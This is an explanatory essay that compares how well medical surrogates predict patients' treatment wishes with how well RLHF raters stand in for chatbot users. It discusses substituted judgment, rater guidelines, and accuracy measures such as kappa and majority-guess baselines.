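# How well one person's judgments can stand in for another's values in AI feedback

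## What it means to judge on someone else's behalf

A stand-in is anyone who judges on behalf of another person. When a man is in a coma after a stroke and doctors ask his wife whether to keep him on a ventilator, she acts as his surrogate, the medical term for someone who decides for a patient who cannot. A contractor who reads a stranger's question to a chatbot and picks the better of two answers is also a stand-in. AI companies call such people raters, annotators or labellers. The wife's choice determines one man's treatment, while the contractor's becomes training data for a model that the stranger and many other people will use.

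Medical researchers have repeatedly tested how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. They ask patients who can still speak what they would want, ask relatives to guess, and find the guesses right in about 68% of cases. Raters do something that looks similar, but under quite different conditions. Applying the medical results to raters is therefore an inference, and whether it holds depends on what surrogates and raters are each supposed to do.

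### The surrogate's task

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe the arrangement in most US states. If the patient named a surrogate in advance, that person decides. Otherwise the next of kin decides, as determined by the state's ranking of relationships. Either way, the surrogate has to make the decision the patient would have made, a rule known as substituted judgment. A wife deciding about dialysis for her comatose husband should base the decision on whether he would have accepted it, even if she would choose differently for herself.

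The main alternative to substituted judgment is to decide by the patient's best interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces substituted judgment to respect for autonomy and the best-interests standard to beneficence, the duty to do people good. Under the traditional best-interests standard, the decision-maker considers what a reasonable person would want, emphasizing general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain.

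Suppose the man on the ventilator had always called himself a fighter and told his family never to stop treatment. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to stay alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stand-in who went by what reasonable people want would probably switch the machine off, while one using substituted judgment would follow the man's own wishes and keep it on.

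On the orthodox legal view, a patient's written instructions come first, followed by substituted judgment. The best-interests standard applies only when nobody knows enough about the patient's values to work out what they would have chosen, or when the patient was never able to make such a choice. UK courts instead decide by the patient's best interests and count past wishes as part of them. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because much of what is good for people is getting what they care about.

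Surrogates do not always follow the rule. Relias Media's *Study*, a news report on research led by the physician Rohit Devnani, describes surrogates who gave more weight to what they thought best for the patient than to the patient's own preferences. Devnani's team had expected the opposite. Raters may also depart from a developer's instruction to judge for someone else, so the instruction alone does not show how they judged.

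### From a rating to a trained model

Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a language model that can already produce fluent text.

1. The developer takes a prompt, often one that a real user typed.
2. The model produces two or more answers to it.
3. A rater picks the better answer, or ranks them all.
4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters picked come out higher.
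5. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers earn high scores.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the standard formula behind the fourth step:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that A wins, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices in the data. Raters made those choices, so the formula predicts what raters would choose. It has no term for the person who wrote the prompt, so two users who type the same words get the same scores for the same answers, however much the users differ.

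Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the choices, and some developers have an AI model do the rating. In both cases, someone or something other than the user still decides which answer is better.

### What developers tell raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and unusually well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI asked them to infer, as best they could, what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Under OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations, a helpful answer to a user should address "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it."

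That is close to substituted judgment. But for close calls, the same OpenAI instructions told raters to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive" if an assistant were helping them with the task. The rater then uses their own preference as a guide to the user's. Psychologists call this projection, and it works only to the extent that the two people want the same thing.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters "are not the users who generated the prompts", so a rater could take a prompt to mean something the user did not intend. Raters had written about a fifth of the prompts in the reward model's training set, and customers had written the rest. Raters also could not see the context in which anyone would use an answer. OpenAI at first asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the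 output would be used. Raters marked about 8% of the prompts in that training set as ambiguous, a figure that leaves out any prompts they misread without noticing the ambiguity.

Instructions from 2025 are longer and stricter, but raters are still supposed to judge by what the user wanted. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full guidelines for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA collected to train reward models. An answer gets the lowest helpfulness rating if it "completely missed the essence of what the user wanted." Raters must justify their choices without first-person statements such as "I think that". They may use personal preference only to decide between answers that are otherwise about equal, and may then rate the one they prefer only "slightly better". In a few places, NVIDIA told raters what to assume about the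 user. If an answer is in the wrong language, for example, they are to assume that the user is fluent in English.

Banning "I think" changes how raters write up a choice but gives them no new information about what the user wanted, and the guidelines include no step for finding that out.

Three studies from 2026 asked people to judge responses in different ways. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which built a benchmark for testing AI judges, had annotators consider which response was most helpful and satisfactory "for the user". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants choose the answer they would prefer to receive themselves. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had six annotators read a description of a person along with a coding prompt and judge which response better served that person. The researchers told them explicitly that correctness was not the criterion. All three procedures yield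 a record that A beat B, and these records would look alike in a training file.

Web search raters also have to judge on other people's behalf. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) for the people who rate its search results contain a section headed "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale", meaning the region they rate for. The heading used to be "Raters Must Represent the User", according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds*, and the revised text also told raters to keep personal opinions and preferences out of their ratings. The new heading asks raters to represent a population instead of the person who typed the query, and a rater could represent one accurately but not the other.

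### Whose judgment a rating should express

Anyone setting up ratings has to decide what it means to judge on someone else's behalf before hiring raters or writing instructions. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) separates three roles that developers tend to conflate.

In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any rating they disagree with. A written policy helps here. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public document on how its models should behave, and RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* (2024) presented the document's first version as an aid to data labellers as well as researchers.

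Raters who serve as evidence tell designers something the designers do not know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or what a community believes or prefers. Designers who ignore these ratings because they disagree with them lose that information.

The third role is authority. Raters who are a random or representative sample of the public act as a "mini-legislature", and their decision counts because of who they are, even if it is not correct by some outside standard. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority, and thinks the designers must also agree to be bound by the decision.

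Coyne's list does not include predicting what one particular user wants. This task seems to belong under evidence, since there is a fact to find out and the rater may get it wrong. But the fact concerns a single person, which changes what counts as a good rater. A representative panel is the right way to learn what a community prefers, but it can still be wrong about an individual user. Agreement among raters is also weaker evidence than usual, because they can all share the same mistaken picture of that user.

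A hypothetical prompt from Buyl and colleagues shows how much the roles differ. A user writes that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. One answer tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another assures the user that they are healthy and should relax and get enough sleep. The questions below adapt Coyne's sample wordings to this case, except for the last row, which adds the individual user.

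| Role of the rater | Question to the rater | Who could show the rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy on health questions? | The designers |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know about medicine, which answer is more accurate? | A medical expert |
| Evidence about a community | Which answer would most people find more appropriate? | A survey |
| Authority | As a representative of the public, which answer should the chatbot give? | Nobody, so long as the view is a reasonable one |
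| Evidence about one user | Which answer would the person who wrote this prefer? | That person |

A frightened user may well want the soothing answer, but a doctor would reject it because nobody can tell from one sentence that a stranger is healthy. The two medical standards therefore apply to chatbot ratings too. The last row is substituted judgment, and a question about which answer would do the user most good would be best interests. A rater who is asked only "which answer is better?" has to choose among all of these without guidance. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion", and in their example raters choose different answers depending on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and calming the patient. Coyne suspects that such underspecified instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree.

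Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, with good reason. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers", and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with researchers' rankings. But the researchers wanted raters to infer the user's intent. Coyne allows for this kind of nesting, in which designers want raters to track someone else's judgment, and says that raters should then be selected for their skill at doing so. OpenAI used four selection criteria: agreement with researchers about sensitive content, agreement with researchers' rankings, handling of sensitive prompts, and self-assessed ability to identify speech that various groups would find sensitive. None of these tested whether an applicant could infer what a user wanted.

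Coyne advises splitting the rating task into parts and choosing a role for the raters in each. Raters would provide evidence about factual accuracy and about community standards on offensiveness, and they would act as an authority on political controversy. On style, they would mainly act as an extension of the designers, because Coyne argues that a company may decide how its own product sounds. The company's right to choose doesn't settle whether users are better served by a tone they like, and Coyne grants that raters may know things about customers that the designers do not.

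The split seems right, and it shows where the comparison with surrogates applies. The user's wishes decide much of what developers call helpfulness, including what the user was asking for, how much detail to give, and which of two sound answers is more useful. On those points the rater is predicting another person's choice, much as the wife at the bedside is. The comparison does not extend to whether a dose is correct or whether an answer endangers other people, because the user's wishes do not decide those questions.

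### Where patients and users differ

The comparison has limits, and some of them favour the AI developer.

Substituted judgment exists because some patients cannot say what they want, but a chatbot's users usually can. The chatbot can ask them a clarifying question, and both OpenAI's and NVIDIA's instructions treated that as the right response to some unclear prompts. It is also easier to test how well a rater stands in for a user. Researchers cannot learn what a patient in a coma wants, so they study hypothetical cases, whereas a developer could show a user two real answers and record the choice. However, the user has usually gone by the time a rater sees the prompt. NVIDIA's raters started in August 2024 on prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, one ending in April 2024 and the other in April 2023. In the longer conversations, Wang and colleagues had also replaced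 the chatbot's earlier answers with new ones, so the users' later messages were replies to text that the raters never saw.

Unlike the wife, who has years of shared life to draw on, a rater is a stranger to the user. Half of the prompts in the training set for InstructGPT's reward model were 64 tokens or shorter, roughly fifty words, and a prompt was often all the rater had. OpenAI concedes that the assistant itself "rarely knows the user's full situation", and a rater hardly knows more. Knowing less could make strangers' judgments worse than relatives', but strangers also have less at stake, with no grief and no personal reason to keep the user alive, so we need evidence to tell which group judges better.

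A single surrogate decision carries far higher stakes than a single AI rating. More than 90% of the scenarios in the surrogate studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, while a poor rating might favour a chattier recipe. Developers may even remove the more serious cases. NVIDIA had raters skip any prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which would probably include the tired user's prompt. But Buyl and colleagues point out that small choices add up, and that a model in use repeats the same behaviour across millions of conversations without the slow review that corrects judges' rulings.

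Finally, a surrogate decides for one patient, so a wife who misjudges what her husband would want affects only his treatment. Developers pool many people's ratings into one reward model that is used for everybody. Pooling may cancel the raters' errors if they tend to err in different directions, or build those errors into the model if they tend to err in the same direction.

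## Measuring how often a stand-in is right

The 68% figure for surrogates means little on its own. A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and if 95% of patients would say yes, anyone who answers yes for every patient scores 95% without knowing any of them. The score also depends on which questions are asked. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of research comparing surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers, lists one study in which surrogates averaged 63% but ranged from 17% to 97% across scenarios. When Shalowitz and colleagues looked only at life-saving treatments in health states that public surveys had covered, surrogates' agreement rose from 68% to 78%. They suspect that these scenarios were easier.

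### Setting up the test

A usable test has four steps.

1. Ask the person what they want and record the answer.
2. Ask the stand-in to predict that answer without seeing or hearing it.
3. Count the matches, using a rule fixed beforehand.
4. Compare the result with chance, with the majority guess (predicting the most common answer for everybody) and with the repeat-answer ceiling (the limit set by how often people change their own answers).

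Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 pairs in a Michigan emergency department. The patients had come in for something other than a stroke, and each chose a companion as surrogate. The surrogate left the area while the patient made choices about four imagined strokes, which kept their answers independent. The surrogate then heard the same scenarios in identical wording and made a choice before rating how sure they were that the patient had chosen the same. Because of the identical wording and the order of the questions, some surrogates may have answered for themselves, but Bryant and colleagues count every answer as a prediction of the patient's choice.

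Keeping an AI stand-in blind takes more work, because its input may contain the answer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans from interviews and surveys. They excluded the test questions from the input, and dropped test questions that overlapped heavily with the interview or with other survey questions.

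The rule for counting matches can change the result a lot. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of what older adults know about their partners' end-of-life wishes, separates exact matches from answers that only have the right tendency, such as "very important" where the partner had said "important". A researcher could report accuracy by either standard. Even by the looser one, 41.8% of respondents were wrong about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die.

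Ties and weak preferences cause the same problem when people judge AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 usable judgments from users but tested its reward model only on the 291 pairs where a user had called one answer much better. The model's 72.8% accuracy therefore applies only to the clearest third of the judgments.

Park and colleagues give all the comparison figures that step 4 calls for. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, random guessing scored 35% and the most common answer scored 59.3%. The best simulation that used only a prompt, with no extra training, scored 72.8%. Participants who answered again two weeks later matched themselves 79.5% of the time. The simulation therefore got about two thirds of the way from 59.3 to 79.5. This is more informative than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which makes the simulation look 92% as accurate as the person, because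 the same division gives the most common answer 75% even though it uses no information about any individual.

Readers often can't do this calculation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on AI models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across multiple questions, and none reported how accurate the average answer would have been as a prediction. When Ahn and colleagues calculated this for one of the datasets, the average answer reached 92.6% of participants' own retest accuracy, while the AI model reached 89.0%.

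### How 87% agreement can be worse than no knowledge at all

In one of the stroke scenarios, people chose between the clot-dissolving drug tPA and a procedure to remove the clot. The table shows who wanted the procedure.

| | Patient: yes | Patient: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: yes | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Surrogate: no | 17 | 172 | 189 |
| Total | 19 | 181 | 200 |

Patient and surrogate gave the same answer in 174 of 200 pairs, which is 87% agreement. But hardly anyone in either group wanted the procedure, so most pairs would have matched even if the surrogates had known nothing about the patients. Kappa corrects for this:

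kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often patients and surrogates would agree if they were paired at random. In this sample, 9.5% of patients and 5.5% of surrogates said yes. Random pairs would both say yes 0.095 × 0.055 = 0.5% of the time and both say no 0.905 × 0.945 = 85.5% of the time, so they would agree 86.0% of the time. Kappa is then (0.870 − 0.860) / (1 − 0.860), or about 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Predicting "no" for everybody would have been right for 181 patients, or 90.5%, compared with 87.0% for the surrogates, whom the patients had chosen themselves.

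Bryant and colleagues think kappa is unfair here. They call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox" and suggest using Gwet's AC1 instead, which assumes much less agreement by chance when one answer dominates. They report an AC1 of 0.87 for this scenario, though the usual formula gives 0.85 on their counts. Even by this measure, the surrogates do worse than a blanket "no", which scores 0.90 on the same formula.

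Still, they are right that kappa can mislead. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models use stored preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0, as it always is when one party never varies their answer. That doesn't mean they were bad at the job, but one rejection in 200 is too few to tell whether they were good at spotting faulty pairs. In the stroke scenario, surrogates had 19 chances to spot a patient with an unusual wish, and they spotted two. The sample is small, but I would trust that count over either kappa or the agreement rate.

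The same thing happened in the other three scenarios, two of which asked about joining a trial of an experimental treatment. In the standard trial, patients had an even chance of getting either treatment, while in the adaptive trial the odds shifted towards whichever was doing better.

| Scenario | Surrogates' agreement | Majority guess | Kappa | Patient yes, surrogate no | Patient no, surrogate yes |
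|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 4 | 4 |
| Clot removal or tPA | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 17 | 9 |
| Standard trial or tPA | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 34 | 18 |
| Adaptive trial or tPA | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 59 | 43 |

Across all four scenarios, surrogates matched patients 76.5% of the time, and the majority guess would have matched them 81.1% of the time. The surrogates' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the adaptive-trial scenario, where they did no better than chance, they rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average, only slightly below their ratings in the other scenarios.

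The majority guess has to be based on the answers of people other than the person being predicted. In the stroke study this makes no difference, since leaving out any one patient never changes the most common answer. A majority from a different population may do worse. The most common answers in Park and colleagues' own sample scored 59.3%, while those in a public survey scored 56.3% on a slightly smaller set of questions.

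Even so, predictions based on what most people want can be as accurate as relatives' predictions. Shalowitz and colleagues used public surveys to build a rule that predicts a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts refusal. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4%. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, likewise found that the surrogates of 401 older outpatients were no more accurate than predictions based on the group's most common preferences.

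The majority guess is useful as a baseline, because a stand-in who can't beat it has not shown any knowledge of the individual. But it is not a good way to treat people. It is wrong for everyone with an unusual wish, including the man who told his family never to stop treatment. In the clot-removal scenario, following it would have denied the procedure to all 19 patients who wanted it.

### How often people agree with themselves

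Some of a stand-in's errors may come from the person, who might have answered differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has direct evidence on AI users. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. (That 68% also happens to be the figure for surrogates is a coincidence.)

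Researchers often treat such a repeat rate as the limit on a stand-in's accuracy, but the true limit can be higher. Suppose each person would pick one of two answers 80% of the time. They would repeat themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a stand-in who always chose each person's more likely answer would be right 80% of the time. If people were instead certain about 36% of choices and tossed a coin for the rest, they would also repeat themselves 68% of the time, but no stand-in could be right more often than that. For a choice between two answers, a repeat rate of r puts the limit between r and (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2, provided that the person's leanings do not change between the first and second time of asking and the first answer does not influence the second.

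Patients seem steadier than those ten AI users. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences were stable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) misquotes this result when it says that only 70% of preferences are stable, because 70% is a threshold that most of the studies exceeded, not an estimate.

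Individual studies often find much higher rates. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues report in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* that about 86% of older Americans gave the same answer in 2012 and 2018. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) gives the same percentage for 85 people in Granada, Spain, after 18 months. By the formula above, a repeat rate of 86% puts the limit between 86% and 92%. Patients' inconsistency could then explain at most 14 of the 32 percentage points that surrogates miss. The studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the error comes from the surrogates.

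*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a more recent review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients, looks far less reassuring. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their preferences. But the review counted anyone who changed at least once, and some studies asked patients up to seven times. When a study gave several figures, the review used the highest.

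Asking patients more often produces more changes in their answers, even when their values stay the same. If each patient has a 10% chance of giving an untypical answer each time, asking twice will show a change in 18% of patients, and asking five times will show one in 41%. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, report that 81% of 104 patients had the same preference after one month, while 32% changed at least once during the study. Only the 81% figure, which compares two answers from each patient, should be used to set a ceiling on a stand-in's accuracy.

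The ceiling also depends on the question. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Over that time, 61% of them were consistent about how important it was to extend their lives, while at least 80% were consistent about each of the other five goals, such as being comfortable or staying independent. They answered "don't know" more often about extending life, so some of the inconsistency may have come from people who were undecided.

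### Noise or a changed mind

We can't expect a stand-in to predict an answer that changes because the person was tired or had no firm view. But if the person's values have changed, a stand-in who predicts the new answer is right, even though that prediction would be scored as wrong against the old one.

The direction of the changes can help distinguish real changes in preference from noise. Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, asked older outpatients about the same treatments three times over two years. Every shift in the group's most common preferences was towards refusing treatment, which is hard to explain as noise. Jabbarian and colleagues found no consistent direction among their cancer patients, as one would expect if much of the change was noise. In Granada, people were more likely to change their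 preferences if they had fallen ill or lost a relative, which suggests that some of the changes were real.

The evidence on whether judgments become less stable over time is mixed. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary of research by Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and others, reports that stability fell as the gap between interviews grew. For four severe conditions, including coma, a quarter to a third of those who first called the condition worse than death later called it better than death. Murali and colleagues found a clear link between stability and the number of times people were asked, but no clear link with the time between interviews. Their analysis included only 15 studies, however, and its estimate for time is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

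Murali and colleagues found that hopelessness, depression and a recent hospital stay were all associated with changed preferences. A wish that someone holds only while depressed is not random, but it may not express their settled values either. Asking again can reveal such a change, but someone still has to decide which answer should count.

Most of the flips were probably noise, because three days is a short time for AI users' values to change and the slight preferences were the least stable choices. This inference is based on ten people. A developer could test it by asking some users again after a few days and others after several months. Similar rates of change in the two groups would point to noise, while a higher rate after several months would point to real shifts in what users want.

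### Raters who agree with each other

Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are accurate, but developers may be tempted to use it as a substitute because they can measure it without consulting the user. Two people who both predicted "no" for every patient in the clot-removal scenario would always agree, yet they would be wrong about all 19 patients who wanted the procedure.

Research on emotions shows the gap in real data. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) had people chat with what they believed was a customer-service bot and then label the emotions in their own messages. Trained outsiders then labelled the same messages, and their agreement with the writers was only about 0.21 on alpha, a chance-corrected measure interpreted much like kappa. The paper also cites earlier work by Troiano and colleagues, in which readers of personal stories agreed more with one another than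 with the writers.

AI raters show the same problem. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), language models generally agreed with each other more than human annotators did. The models also matched the writers' own labels better than the human annotators did on most emotions, but agreement with those labels was still low, with kappa between 0 and 0.45 across humans and models.

### Which way the errors run

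A single accuracy figure treats all mistakes alike. In the standard-trial scenario, surrogates agreed with patients 74% of the time, but they gave the same answer as 139 of the 157 patients who wanted to stay out and only 9 of the 43 who wanted to join. The two kinds of error also do different harm. Surrogates who wrongly refused would deny 34 patients something they wanted, while those who wrongly agreed would enrol 18 in an experiment against their wishes.

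AI judges can also be biased in one direction. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that drew on a user's stored personal details with answers that did not. Automatic judges chose the personalized answer substantially more often than the users did, and their overall accuracy was close to that of always guessing the more common choice. Training a model on those judgments would push it towards more personalization than users want, and a developer could not tell the direction of the error from the accuracy figure alone.

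### Questions to ask of any reported accuracy

- Who supplied the correct answers: the person concerned, or another rater?
- Was the stand-in asked to predict the person's answer, and kept from seeing it?
- Which cases did the researchers leave out, and how did they count ties, near misses and "don't know"?
- What would the majority guess have scored on the same cases?
- How often did people repeat their own answers, after how long, and over how many askings?
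- How many errors ran in each direction, and how many of the people with unusual wishes did the stand-in recognize?
- How many people, as opposed to judgments, does each figure rest on?

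## How well relatives predict patients' treatment choices

The 68% figure for surrogates comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: a systematic review*, which Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published in 2006. They searched medical databases and the reference lists of earlier papers, and found 16 studies that asked patients and surrogates separately about hypothetical situations. The studies used 151 scenarios and collected 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs, an average of seven or eight per pair.

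One scenario asked patients to imagine that a major stroke had left them "in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine", and that after a few months the doctor had decided they were unlikely to wake up. Patients had to say whether they would have told the doctor to try to revive them or let them die if their heart stopped. The surrogate then had to guess the patient's answer.

The scenario leaves a lot open to interpretation. For example, "unlikely" could mean one chance in three or one in a thousand, and a husband who reads it differently from his wife may mispredict her choice even if he knows her wishes perfectly. This probably explains some of the 32% of predictions that were wrong, though nobody has measured how many.

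Later reviews have found broadly similar results. In *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, Spalding (2021) examined 25 studies and found that they generally agreed on how poorly surrogates predict, but that their methods were inconsistent and their results might not apply widely. The 2024 review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers only research that included dementia or cognitive impairment. It found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half the studies between 64% and 75%.

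Accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, but both extremes come from a single trial with 14 pairs. All eight surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, while only a third of those who had just heard a description did. The median also gives that trial the same weight as a survey of 2,750 couples, and it combines treatment choices with questions about residential care and personal values.

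Differences between conditions within one study are more informative. In a study of 235 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 71% of the time for severe dementia and 36% for stroke. In another study, of 60 pairs, accuracy was 51% for the patient's current health, 36% for severe stroke and coma, and 30% for cancer. Scores that low would be surprising for yes-or-no questions, so extra answer options or strict scoring may explain part of the gap.

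A recent Swiss survey shows that surrogates may be largely unaware of their own errors. In *I Wish I Knew*, 667 people aged 50 and over predicted their partner's wishes about three treatments the partner might face, and got an average of 1.9 right. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The most common answers in the sample were to want resuscitation (63.3%), to forgo life-prolonging treatment when recovery was unlikely (94.6%), and to accept reduced awareness in exchange for relief from unbearable symptoms (59.1%). Anyone who gave those three answers for every partner would have averaged about 2.2 right. Some of the shortfall may come from people who admitted they didn't know.

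Patients are optimistic about their relatives' predictions too. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), 87% of chronically ill older patients expected their family to represent their wishes about resuscitation accurately. Relatives' and doctors' agreement with the patients ranged from 59% to 88%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, never exceeded 0.3.

### A rule that knew nothing about the patient

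In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that predicted 78.5% of patients' treatment choices correctly, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. The rule was based on opinion research, which found that most Americans regarded a permanent coma, or a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate, as no better than death. Many also wanted life-saving treatment if it offered even a 1% chance of a condition they found acceptable, so the rule set its threshold at 1%.

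To test the rule, they used scenarios from the earlier studies that reported both the surrogates' accuracy and the share of patients who wanted treatment. They dropped scenarios that did not involve a life-saving treatment, did not describe the treatment or the likely outcome, or described an outcome the opinion research had not covered. Many of the remaining scenarios gave no odds, so the rule predicted "no" when the wording was pessimistic and "yes" when it was optimistic. For the coma scenario above, it would predict that every patient refuses resuscitation, and it would be 80% accurate if 80% of patients refused.

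This selection probably explains why both the rule and the surrogates were more than 68% accurate. The remaining scenarios tended to involve the patient's current health, or familiar situations such as coma and resuscitation, on which people largely agree. Predicting choices accurately in these scenarios requires less knowledge of the individual.

Surrogates may have tied with the rule because they applied the common view themselves, or because they knew some patients' unusual wishes but made mistakes about other patients. For example, they would have matched the rule's score if they had recognized half of the patients with unusual wishes, all of whom the rule missed, and misjudged about 14% of the patients with ordinary wishes.

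A much larger survey comes closer to separating them. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, studied 2,750 married couples, mostly in their sixties. In each couple, the partner who had graduated from a Wisconsin high school in 1957 predicted the other's choices. Everyone imagined a serious illness with very low chances of survival. In one version they were mentally intact but in severe, constant pain. In the other they had little pain but a limited ability to speak, walk or recognize people. The choice was to continue all treatment or to stop everything that prolonged life.

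| How the prediction is made | Right about pain | Right about cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, given how often each answer occurs | 68.8% | 85.5% |
| The predictor's own preference | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| The predictor's actual guess about the spouse | 74.1% | 87.0% |
| "Stop treatment" for everybody | 79.9% | 92.5% |

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of which spouses were misjudged. In the pain scenario, about 20 of every 100 spouses wanted treatment to continue, and their partners recognized this for about seven of them. Guessing "stop" for everyone would have missed those seven, but it would have been right about the roughly 13 spouses who wanted to stop and whose partners guessed "continue". In the cognitive scenario, partners recognized only about one in four of the spouses who wanted to continue.

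So these husbands and wives did know something about each other, but they couldn't tell when that knowledge was good enough to override the usual answer, and they lost more accuracy than they gained by departing from it. This suggests that a stand-in should start from what most people want and depart from it only on specific evidence, such as the ventilator patient's instruction never to stop treatment. No study in this survey tested that approach.

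Measured accuracy also depends on how a study treats uncertain answers. Moorman and colleagues left out people who said they didn't know, including 9.3% of the predictors in the pain scenario. A later analysis of the same 2,750 couples, listed in the dementia review, counted uncertainty separately and reported accuracy between 62% and 77%.

Studies of older outpatients had similar results. Smucker and colleagues, who found surrogates no better than the majority guess, asked about four treatments in each of nine illness scenarios. Houts and colleagues used the same design over two years and found that the majority guess was more accurate than surrogates. Their model made only 27 of 36 possible predictions because it left out questions on which the majority was too small. Two years later, four of the 27 questions no longer had a large enough majority, and five others now did. The original model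 was still more accurate than surrogates who were making new predictions. The model also remained more accurate than surrogates when the researchers added facts such as age and gender.

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested three uses for such a prediction. Doctors could show it to the surrogate as an aid, use it instead of the surrogate, or let people choose between the two while they were still well. They also expected that a version using the patient's age, education, religion and other characteristics would do better than their crude rule. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) has since presented a working prototype. But some patients may prefer a decision by their daughter to a slightly more accurate one by a computer.

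### Doctors do worse than families

Doctors don't seem to predict what patients want any better than relatives do, even though they understand the treatments better and are less emotionally involved.

*Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions* (Coppola et al., 2001) compared how well family surrogates and two groups of doctors predicted patients' treatment choices. The 24 primary care doctors predicted the choices of their own patients, 82 older people in all. The 17 hospital doctors, who worked in emergency and critical care, had never met the patients. Families were more accurate than the doctors, and the hospital doctors did worst when they had no written instructions.

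An advance directive, a document in which patients record their wishes, helped the hospital doctors predict patients' choices in some scenarios if it stated what the patients wanted in specific situations. The same document did not help the primary care doctors, perhaps because they already knew most of what it contained or trusted their own impression of the patient more.

Druley, Ditto and colleagues (1993), in *Physicians' Predictions of Elderly Outpatients’ Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment*, had 17 doctors predict the wishes of 57 patients and then interview those patients about what they wanted. Hearing the patients' answers improved the doctors' predictions, but longer careers and longer acquaintance with the patient did not.

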